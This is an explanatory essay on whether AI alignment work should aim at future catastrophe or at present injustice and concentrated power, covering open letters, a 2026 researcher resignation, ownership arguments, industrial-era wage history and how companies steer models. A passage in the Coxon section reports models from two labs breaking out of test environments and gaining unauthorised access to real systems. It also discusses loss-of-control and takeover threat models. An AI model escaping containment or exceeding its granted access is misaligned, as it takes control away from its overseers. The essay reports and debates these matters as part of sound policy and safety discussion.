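# Should AI alignment work aim at the world after advanced AI, or at present injustice and concentrated power?

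## What the two sides disagree about

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The two sides disagree about what this work should be for. One holds that AI will soon do most of the work people do now, and that alignment will determine whether the world afterwards is good. The other replies that the companies and governments that own AI benefit from present arrangements and will not use it against their own interests. This side thinks alignment work should start with the harm AI does today and with who controls it.

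The word "alignment" has a narrow and a wide sense, and the reply is stronger against the narrow one. A system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what those who control it want. It has *social alignment* if its behaviour also serves the people it affects who do not control it. A lender's scoring program that rejects exactly the applicants the lender wanted to reject has perfect intent alignment, but those applicants may still have a grievance. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) includes this ambiguity in its glossary, which defines alignment as the degree to which a system does what we want and adds that people contest what "what we want" means. The reply is hard to resist when it is made against intent alignment, because such a system will repair an injustice only if its owners want it repaired. Against social alignment, the reply is a prediction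 that nobody with the means to build such a system will choose to, and that prediction could be wrong.

The *transition* is the period in which AI comes to do most of the work people now do. The *post-transition future* is the world afterward, including who holds wealth and power. One fear about this future is *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against the wishes of everyone responsible for directing them, in a way nobody can reverse. Many who fear this call it an *existential risk*, meaning that it could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

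The critics start from injustices that need no such future:

- American judges used risk scores that wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones.
- Chicago used computer-made "heat maps" of people likely to be involved in a shooting, which made those people likelier targets for the police and did not reduce crime.
- Workers who filter the output of generative AI systems suffer post-traumatic stress disorder.

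Crawford and Calo (2016) cite the court and police cases; the workers come from a statement by DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute.

Concentrated power takes several forms. Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* describes firms that own the computing, cloud services, data and software on which governments and armies increasingly depend, so that governments exercise authority through private systems. The most extreme form is *extreme power concentration*, in which a small group makes all the important decisions with no effective check on it. The AI systems may be doing exactly what that group tells them to do. Either extreme power concentration or loss of control could lead to *lock-in*, in which an arrangement of power or values lasts for a very long time because those who benefit from it can prevent change.

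### Three questions in one dispute

The two sides disagree partly about what will happen. This part of the disagreement involves four claims: owners steer a technology towards their own advantage; an aligned system adds to the power of whoever controls it; an unaligned system endangers everybody, including its owners; and automation could lock in the distribution of wealth and power for a very long time. Evidence can count for or against each of them. A person can accept all four without contradiction, so the two sides are not simply denying each other's facts.

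The two sides could agree on every probability and still disagree about what is owed to whom. One could hold that a defendant kept in jail by a bad score has a claim that no number of future people can outweigh, while the other could hold that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Two answers to this moral question are longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and the view that the worst off come first, and no experiment will decide between them.

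The two sides also disagree about which work can make a difference, and funding should depend on the answer. Even when a risk is enormous or an injustice is plain, a given research grant or regulation may do nothing to reduce it. This disagreement includes the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to the harm AI does now. It also includes each side's claims about what its own remedies can achieve (technical research, audits, liability, a pause, public ownership).

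Many of the bad arguments in this field use evidence about one of these questions to answer another. For example, the harm AI does now is not evidence that extinction is unlikely. Extinction would be worse than bias, but that does not show that alignment research makes extinction less likely.

### From a warning in *Nature* to the open letters

In 2016, years before ChatGPT, Crawford and Calo, who had helped organise White House workshops on AI, complained in *Nature* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from systems already in use in hospitals and courtrooms. They pointed out that there was no agreed method for assessing how such systems affect a population over time. Companies complied with rules and fixed problems after scandals, designers asked prospective users about their values, and commentators ran thought experiments about superintelligence and runaway trolleys.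 The designers' methods were useful but tended to assume that somebody would build the system anyway. Crawford and Calo wanted a "social-systems analysis" that would study effects on all parties from conception to regulation. Their examples make a good case that deployed systems did harm, but they offered little evidence that researchers were being distracted, beyond the remark that hypothetical cases had dominated public debate.

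The dispute became public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It warned of "loss of control of our civilization" and said such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". It also called for audits, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

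Within days Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper on language models the letter cited, replied through DAIR. They agreed with the letter that unelected leaders should not make decisions about AI and that synthetic media should be watermarked. But they objected that it addressed none of the ongoing harms: exploited workers and taken data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This objection is fair for workers and data, which the letter does not mention, but less fair for synthetic media, since the letter's first question was whether to let machines fill information channels with propaganda. The deeper disagreement was about who should decide. DAIR did not want academics making these decisions either, and asked that the people AI systems harm most have a say, including migrants at automated borders, gig workers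 and artists. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern machine learning, left Google so that he could speak about AI's dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, answered that the risks were already here and not in "a science fiction future". Hundreds of researchers and executives then signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June, *Nature*'s *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which brings firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group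 of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both of *Nature*'s objections concern the effects of doomsday talk, not whether the danger is real.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle, while the agency's engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, which Price and Connelly offer as a very crude upper limit on tolerable risk when all of humanity is at stake. By that standard, nobody, including the journal *Nature*, was justified in dismissing the danger from advanced AI. This is a good argument against dismissing the danger, but it doesn't establish how much to spend, or on what. Price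 and Connelly see no need to choose between future dangers and present harms, since people can worry about both.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, denied that the choice could be avoided so easily. Its 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, says the group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how longtermists handle them, for three reasons. First, longtermists treat superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, as inevitable, so people ask only how to align it and not which systems they want. Second, they present personal guesses about unprecedented events as if they were measured frequencies. Third, they appear neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but their calculations leave out rights and dignity, which have no numerical value. The paper argues that genuine dialogue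 is impossible as long as one framework "is designed to override the other".

Müller and Spielkamp's main example is the plan to align superintelligent AI and then rely on it for everything else, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call "tempting". This is the view of the first person in the dispute, nearly word for word. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn, as the position paper notes, that some challenges will arrive before superintelligence can help, and they list AI-enabled autocracy among them. They are therefore a poor example of people who think alignment is enough. Müller and Spielkamp make a stronger argument when they describe a causal chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, this ruins cooperation, and a society that cannot cooperate fails to meet existential threats. If that chain holds, work on present harm is also work on the far future.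 They call the chain comparably plausible to catastrophe from misaligned AI, and they concede that their claim of a bias against such complex chains needs empirical research.

### The dispute after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10 per cent.

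Coxon's claim was narrower than the headlines suggested. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had spent only four months at Anthropic, left before any of his shares vested, and had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared what the pressure to race would do later. A critic of corporate power could have made the same argument about incentives.

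The critics mostly addressed a different question. By the middle of the month, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk were all urging a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called existential talk a convenient way to avoid known harms, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She wisely set aside what the executives sincerely believe, since her argument does not depend on a profit motive and Coxon's lost shares are evidence against one in his case. An essay on the affair in Prospect, a British magazine, quotes the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's warning that people who build regulations around a future fantasy "lose sight of where the real power lies". From the other political direction, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump, accused Anthropic of spreading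 fear to capture its regulators.

In the autumn, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems and rejected any "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence. On 23 October, Grossman (2026) answered in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying, but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

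Mittelstadt and Wachter could have written that in 2023, but the evidence had changed since then. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) recounts that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those incidents make "science fiction" a weaker answer to warnings about extinction, though they do not show that extinction is likely.

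### Why "AI ethics versus AI safety" is a bad description

Newspapers and researchers tend to sort people into an "ethics" camp and an "alignment" camp. Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotypes of each in order to challenge them. In these stereotypes, people in the ethics camp care about bias, labour and inequality, see society as the root of the problem, and think the excitement about AI is unjustified. People in the alignment camp care about extinction, see the problem as technical, and are motivated by longtermism.

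The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are misleading, because longtermism is itself a position in ethics and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the people the police stop. "Near-term" and "long-term" are no better. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes dropping them because many leading experts think the "long-term" event may come this decade. One of the cases in Crawford and Calo's warning concerns both camps. A program that predicted complications of pneumonia recommended that doctors send asthma patients home, although these patients were at high risk. The hospital had always moved them straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people needing further care. The program put current patients at risk, and it was also a clear failure of intent alignment, since no doctor wanted high-risk patients sent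 home.

Bristow and colleagues trace many of the disputes about urgency and money to a disagreement over how likely AI agents are to escape all control. If they are right, evidence about that likelihood could settle much of the dispute, but not the part that comes from different values. One group leans towards the greatest total benefit, including for future generations, and the other towards helping those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Both groups support many of the same policies, doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and fear that design flaws built in today will be hard to reverse. The paper shows that some people hold mixed views, but it does not measure how common those views are.

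The two sides may not be equally hostile. Häggström claims that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, though he places himself mostly on the safety side and relies on his own reading of the literature. Bristow and colleagues also record contempt from the safety side, including a dismissal of concerns about present harm as "pet issues".

Many people share the concerns of both camps. Hinton considers the replacement of humans by digital intelligence the more serious threat, but he also says that people must urgently confront bias and discrimination. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan, who both work on AI safety, argue that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction. Seven months after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for laws against both present and future harms.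 In its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, the institute names power concentrated in unaccountable institutions as a danger in its own right.

The same mixture appears among the fiercest critics. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* answers Coxon by pointing to AI that obeys its masters perfectly, such as the targeting systems Israel has used in Gaza, and then calls for governments to nationalise the AI companies and build an international nonproliferation regime. Some writers doubt that AI will cause extinction but still want regulation. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (the term means a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe) is sceptical that machines will have motives of their own, yet holds that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". Sharma and Monalisa respond to Coxon's resignation by asking why the firms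 that stand to gain from moving first should also decide when to stop, a question either camp could have asked.

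## How ownership shapes what a technology is used for

Most critics of the AI companies do not claim that the people who run them are unusually wicked. Their case rests on the position these people occupy, and it fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. A few companies and governments control advanced AI.
2. Those companies and governments gain from existing economic and political arrangements.
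3. They choose which systems to build, for whom, and on what terms.
4. So AI will reproduce the existing arrangements unless some outside power intervenes.

The argument depends most on the claim that owners choose what a technology does. A company can own a technology and like the world as it is, yet have little say in how the technology is used, because competitors undercut it, customers find uses it never planned, or a court forbids what it wanted. The conclusion also depends on an assumption critics rarely state, that owners' choices have the effects the owners want, when a firm can undermine its own position by accident.

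The words "unless some outside power intervenes" make the argument hard to test. Whenever a technology did help poor people, a defender can find a nearby strike, law or protest and credit it for the benefits. A fair test has to examine whether benefits also spread where there was little outside pressure, and how long that took.

The premise about control is fairly well supported. *Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in technology firms, recalls that in early 2023 newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI seemed ready to displace the big technology firms. Two years later it counted six main players: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Six firms can still compete fiercely, so this is weaker evidence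 than a monopoly would be, but a newcomer that needs a big firm's money and data centres is not very independent of it.

The report argues that instead of judging AI one product at a time, such as by asking whether ChatGPT is useful, people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. It also claims that AI is mostly used "on us, not by us", to decide who gets resources and opportunities. That claim fits credit scoring and border control well but chatbots poorly, since people choose to use them. Even so, chatbot users have no part in deciding what the company builds next.

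### From finance to lobbying

Owners' interests can enter at every stage of a system's life, starting with funding. According to the AI Now Institute, investors in early 2025 valued OpenAI at $300 billion although it had lost $5 billion, and Anthropic at $61.5 billion although it had burned through $5.6 billion. They were buying a share of a future in which these companies collect a large part of the value AI creates, and the companies now have to try to bring that future about. The institute's report called the boom a bubble with no profitable use in sight, a claim that the industry's growth since then has made harder to defend. Its point about who bears the risk holds even if there is no bubble, because cloud providers rent computing to AI companies whether or not those companies ever make money, and will keep the data centres if the boom ends.

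The critics' strongest quantitative evidence concerns the next stage, the choice of problem. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. They identified the papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 that later patents cited, and searched those patents for words that indicate surveillance. Surveillance patents cited half of these papers from the 1990s and 79 per cent of those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents grew more than fivefold between the two decades, while the number cited only by other patents hardly changed.

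*Nature* published a version of the study in 2025. Nature Asia (2025) reported that, in a random sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans, and that the papers often described people as "objects". Critics want people to ask whose power any AI system increases, and the study makes that question measurable.

The 79 per cent figure needs care because it leaves out every paper that no patent cited, a patent can cite a paper without depending on it, and "data about humans" includes pictures of offices and roads. Ownership of the technology also can't fully explain the result. Kalluri and colleagues found a norm across the whole field, although they expected readers to blame a few rogue institutions. Professors with no stake in a surveillance company chose much the same problems as corporate laboratories. The United States and China, which organise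 their economies very differently, produced far more of this work than any other country. Demand from armies and police forces, which shaped computer vision from its beginnings, probably explains a good deal. Armies and police forces control AI too, but they are not the shareholders whom critics usually have in mind.

AI also needs data and people to prepare it. Gebru's group at DAIR studies the industry's dependence on badly paid workers in insecure jobs, many of them in the Global South. She told TIME that the image of a machine without humans is part of "a concerted effort to hide what's going on". Customers supply data too. According to the AI Now Institute, the agents OpenAI launched in 2025, which browse the web and fill in forms, collect their users' data and ask for invasive permissions. Low pay for labelling work does not by itself prove the ownership argument, since other local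 jobs may pay no better. But ownership does explain why the people who prepare or supply the data have no claim on the resulting product.

Once deployed, an AI system affects people who did not choose it. The AI Now Institute says human rights abuses were already common in immigration enforcement before agencies began using AI there. It also cites MyCity, a project in which New York City spent millions of taxpayers' dollars on flawed AI tools that brought the public no real benefit. MyCity would have helped New Yorkers if it had worked properly, but an immigration enforcement system may do migrants more harm when it works well.

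Lavender, as reported, is the starkest case of a system causing harm by doing what its operators wanted. The Nation draws on a 2024 investigation in +972 by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to develop kill lists early in its war in Gaza. He wrote that the army then attacked the people on the lists in their homes, usually at night, with their families present. Another automated system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked them so that the army could bomb a house after its target had gone in. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that its systems only help analysts check information.

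If Abraham is right, the civilians died for two reasons. Some may have died because the software marked the wrong person, an engineering fault that better intent alignment could reduce. Others died because commanders had decided to bomb family homes. Even if Lavender had made no errors, that decision would have stood, and a more reliable tracker would have made it easier to carry out. The case shows that a system can do what its controllers want and still be a catastrophe for everyone else, which matters for any plan to make AI obedient. But one army's conduct in one war can't show how most owners will use AI.

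In January 2025, Google gave business customers of Workspace, its office software, full access to its Gemini AI and raised the price. The AI Now Institute treats this as a way of locking customers in. A company with years of mail and documents in Workspace will often pay more to avoid moving them, whether or not its staff wanted Gemini. Some customers surely did want it, but we can't tell how many from the price rise alone. The case shows that a firm that already owns software people depend on can spread its AI without persuading each of them to buy it.

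Finally, owners try to shape the rules. The AI Now Institute describes AI companies lobbying for more electricity for data centres, invoking a race with China to win subsidies and avoid scrutiny, and presenting regulation as harmful to innovation. David Sacks, by contrast, thinks Anthropic wants regulation because it would let existing firms operate as a permanent cartel. If opposing rules and asking for them both count as proof of self-interest, nothing a company does could count against the charge. It would be better to ask of each proposed rule who would pay for it and whom it would keep out of the market.

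Scott Timcke, a researcher on technology policy, argues in Africa Is a Country's *The valley is getting wider and deeper* that good intentions inside a company are unlikely to be enough. Where managers have a duty to maximize returns to shareholders, he says, voluntary AI ethics becomes ornamental. He considers alignment a rather vain subject if it only means that a system does what its designers intended, and asks instead whether technicians align AI with human rights or with private property. But Timcke also sees that businesses have different interests. If errors by AI systems lead to large claims for damages, insurers may protect their own money by refusing to cover the use of AI in some professions. Courts can also restrain companies. The AI Now Institute celebrates the American government's success in proving that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising.

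### Toyama's amplifier

The Nation ends its discussion of Lavender by saying that AI "amplifies the worst tendencies of humankind". The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama had developed a general theory of this kind years earlier, after watching many technology projects for the poor fail in developing countries. *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (Toyama, 2011) argues that technology multiplies what people already intend and are able to do, whereas many enthusiasts had assumed that it adds a fixed benefit wherever someone installs it.

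A technology that adds to people's capacities affects inequality differently from one that multiplies them. If one person has a capacity of 10 and another has 2, a technology that adds 5 to each leaves them at 15 and 7. The gap is still 8, but the weaker person now has nearly half as much as the stronger, up from a fifth. A technology that doubles each capacity leaves them at 20 and 4, so the gap grows to 16 and the weaker person still has a fifth as much. If the stronger person also gets a better version of the technology, the weaker person ends up with less than a fifth as much. Someone with no relevant capacity gains nothing from a technology that multiplies it.

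Toyama gives three mechanisms by which technology widens gaps:

- **Access.** Technology costs money to buy and maintain, and companies design for customers who can pay. Africa has an estimated 2,000 languages, yet almost all the software people use there is in European ones.
- **Capacity.** Give a researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village the same computer, and ask each to raise as much money for charity as possible in 24 hours. The researcher will win easily, thanks to education, contacts and confidence.
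- **Motivation.** People who get a computer often use it for entertainment, as office workers do with their phones after a long day. Those who use it to study or manage investments tend to be ahead already.

Toyama cites Mark Warschauer's research in schools, which found that computers helped where teaching was already strong but had no effect or did harm where schools were struggling with the basics. Some years later, in his talk *Technological Amplification in International Development*, he pointed out that four decades of digital innovation in the United States had done little to reduce poverty or restrain inequality. This evidence is weaker than the school studies, because taxes, wages and unions also changed over those decades, and no one knows what American poverty would have been without computers.

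A reply to Toyama in Boston Review argued that most technology projects fail in Silicon Valley too, and that the successes are what matter. On this view, technology will keep improving people's lives as long as somebody produces an iPhone for every few flops. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers from a high failure rate that technology is useless. It doesn't answer the claim about inequality, since a very successful product can improve everybody's life and still do the most for people who were already ahead.

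Toyama's theory supports the critics less directly than it seems to. Many of the projects he studied failed even though their owners sincerely wanted to help the poor. So transferring AI to better owners would not be enough if the people it was meant to serve still lacked schools, clinics or competent officials. The theory also doesn't specify who benefits, since technology can amplify the intentions of a union or a protest movement too.

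One part of the theory may not hold for AI. Toyama wrote about tools that a person has to know how to use, and denied that technology can substitute for missing human ability. An AI system that writes a grant application, finds donors and contacts them would supply some of the skill that the farmer in his thought experiment lacked. It would not supply the connections or the standing, and the researcher may have a better system. Still, the gap in capacity could shrink where the same system is cheap for both. The gap in intention would remain, because a more capable system does not make a corrupt government want to stop being corrupt.

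### What the builders of AI believe

If technology amplifies intentions, it matters what the people building AI intend. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, which wants technology to enhance human bodies and minds;
- extropianism and cosmism, two closely related hopes of settling space and becoming, or creating, new kinds of minds;
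- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create superhuman intelligence;
- rationalism, here a community that tries to improve how people reason;
- effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible;
- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page introducing their paper. They say that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, this produces systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" lets the builders escape accountability. They propose building well-scoped systems instead, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

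Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, concedes that the TESCREAL label captures something. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he thinks a general intelligence would wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. But both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to determine it. People in Silicon Valley who share these premises often fail to notice them. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on little but would look much alike to a medieval peasant.

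But Brennan accuses Torres of treating anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics also give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Torres emphasizes thought experiments in which a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs many certain deaths. Brennan answers that philosophers of every school discuss repugnant cases, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. Torres does show the movement raising funds, advising governments and courting journalists, but all social movements do these things.

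People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still support very different policies because their philosophies differ, as Brennan's example shows. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says that on this estimate an ordinary person should perhaps care a bit more about climate change than people do now, while a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Yet Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, and that AI deserves more worry than climate change if it might cause extinction within 30 years and otherwise doesn't. Brennan goes too far in adding that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it."

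Brennan is right about the label, though, and the ownership argument is stronger without it. A belief's origins don't show whether it is true, and a company that needs to repay its investors would build much the same products under managers who had never heard of longtermism. The beliefs may help explain why these companies aim at AGI in particular. They also give critics a reason to discount the word "safety" when an executive uses it, but they don't show whether a given safety measure works.

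### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

Historical cases provide a test of the ownership argument that present ones can't, because their outcomes are known. The usual example is Britain's Industrial Revolution, when a small class owned the machines and workers had little political power for most of the period. Economic historians have reconstructed who gained.

Allen (2009) used the term *Engels' pause* for the stagnation of wages in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent but the real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

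| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before the average wage began to rise. Meanwhile, the return on capital grew from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth.

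Allen explains both phases with a model in which output depends on labour, capital and land, and savings come from property owners' income. New machines make capital more valuable, so profits rise and wages do not. The owners invest part of their profits in more machines, mills and railways. Once there is enough capital to match the new technology, wages rise along with productivity. In this account, inequality was part of how growth happened, because profits paid for the investment that later raised wages.

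This is the best historical case for patience, and it counts against the claim that gains spread *only* under pressure. Allen's model leaves out unions, factory laws and the widening of the vote, but after he calibrated it, it reproduced the stagnation and the recovery. This shows that the pattern didn't require those forces, though they may still have contributed to it. The model also depends on owners continuing to need workers to run their machines, which people who expect full automation doubt.

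In Allen's figures for the division of national income, labour's share fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its old level by about 1900. By mid-century, capital's share had more than doubled, from 20 per cent to over 40 per cent, and it stayed near that level until the First World War. Land's share declined throughout. Workers therefore recovered their share mostly at the expense of landowners, while the owners of capital kept what they had gained.

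Other historians dispute how bad the pause was. Gregory Clark thinks workers did better than owners, though Allen finds Clark's wage and output series unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, confirms that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of earnings, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both findings can be true because wages kept up with productivity when measured against the price of the goods workers made, but lagged when measured against the price of the goods they bought. On this reading, employers did not take a growing share of what their workers produced.

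Productivity growth was also slow, so there was little to share for some time. ITIF (2020), a policy institute that defends new technology against its sceptics, used an earlier version of this research to point out that wages rose by 12 per cent and output per worker by 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820. Ending the comparison in 1820 makes wage growth look closer to productivity growth, because it leaves out the 1820s, when wages were still flat on Allen's figures but output per worker kept rising. Crafts (2021) offers a stronger defence in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, noting that Britain's population surged in these years and that slow wage growth may count as a good outcome under such pressure.

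Wage records may be misleading, because most estimates of annual income multiply a day's pay by a guess at how many days people worked. *Unreal wages?*, a study of English incomes from 1260 to 1850, used payments to workers hired by the year and found that the older method underestimates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. It attributes England's early growth to an "Industrious Revolution". But if families earned more because they worked more days, their higher incomes are not evidence that owners shared the gains from machines.

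These studies make it unlikely that owners kept all the gains or that workers benefited promptly. Wages did catch up, but only after many of the people who had worked through the pause had died.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson attribute more of the recovery to politics. They argue that gains spread widely when new industries such as the railways created new work, and when workers won the right to organise and vote. This account is compatible with Allen's model, because scarce labour gives workers bargaining power and the right to organise lets them use it.

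### Cheap goods and expensive medicines

People benefit from a technology through cheaper or better products as well as through wages. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and consumers got nearly all the rest. This is the most serious historical evidence against the ownership argument, because it shows that owners can control a technology and try to profit from it while most of the benefit still goes to others.

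The figure is an average for an economy with many competing firms, and it does not show which consumers gained. It also excludes people harmed by a product they never bought, such as a defendant with a bad risk score. Whether AI follows the same pattern depends on how easily rivals can copy it and whether they need the leaders' data centres to do so.

HIV medicines show what can happen when the law stops rivals from copying a product. Effective drug combinations came into use in 1996, and by 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000 at the prices patent holders charged in rich countries. Most people with the virus lived in Africa and could not afford that. Patients' groups campaigned for cheaper drugs, and in February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination for about $350 a year. That April, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law meant to make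 medicines more affordable. Prices would eventually have fallen when the patents expired, but too late for people already living with untreated HIV.

The campaign needed a factory that could make the drugs and an Indian patent law that, at the time, allowed it to. It also relied on the companies that charged so much for the drugs, because they had developed many of them. A critic of the industry can accept this and still say that millions of people would have died under the companies' terms.

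Owners do not always determine a technology's direction at first. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous machines outperform people at more and more tasks, tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite. It offers personal computing and the internet as evidence that technology can develop in a more decentralised way. Both gave many people new capabilities, but the companies that critics now fear most were built on them, so an open start does not guarantee that power will stay dispersed. Siddarth and colleagues also doubt promises that those who gain from AI will share the proceeds later. The British record supports their doubt, since capital kept its larger share of national income for more than half a century.

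The ownership argument therefore holds, but in a weaker form than many critics claim. Benefits spread by default when competitors can copy a product and buyers can afford it. In Britain, wages rose only after decades of growing profits for owners, and historians still disagree about how much pressure was needed to raise them. Where owners could legally exclude others and the people in need had no money, as with HIV drugs, benefits reached those people in time only because somebody forced the change. None of these routes gave the people affected a say in what was built, and only the last reached people who had neither money nor labour that the owners needed.

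## What an aligned system does for those who control it

Owners have always needed other people to run their technology, and those people do not always obey. Foremen ignore instructions, officials leak plans, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. An AI system with perfect intent alignment would do these things only if its controller wanted it to. Alignment therefore offers owners more control over their technology than they have ever had, though researchers usually present it as a protection for humanity as well. How worrying this is depends on who else can influence the system and on what its controllers want.

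### How a company's wishes reach a model

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a huge collection of text. The developer chooses this text and can filter it by removing pages that contain certain words or by having another program judge each page. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, describe this control over the text as the most fundamental form of control. A model cannot provide information that was missing from its training text unless somebody supplies it later. Filtering is also the most expensive control to change, because the developer has to train the model again.

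The developer writes rules for the model's behaviour. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution. In Anthropic's original method, the model criticised and revised its own answers using the rules, and further training rewarded answers that fitted them better. Changing a written rule is easier than collecting thousands of new human judgements.

Most developers collect human judgements too. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices, usually with this formula:

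P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The formula has no term for who the raters were, or for people who are affected by an answer but never rated one. A company that hires different raters, or gives them different instructions, gets a different model.

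After training, the company can still steer the model with a *system prompt*, hidden instructions that come before each conversation, and with filters that block questions or answers. A system prompt costs almost nothing and works immediately, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge or underlying tendencies. Contracts and usage policies determine who may use the model and for what.

| Stage | What outsiders can do | What they usually cannot do |
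|---|---|---|
| Training text | Publish writing that the developer may collect | Decide what the developer filters out |
| Written rules | Criticise them, if the company publishes them | Approve or veto them |
| Human feedback | Work as raters under the company's instructions | Choose the raters or the instructions |
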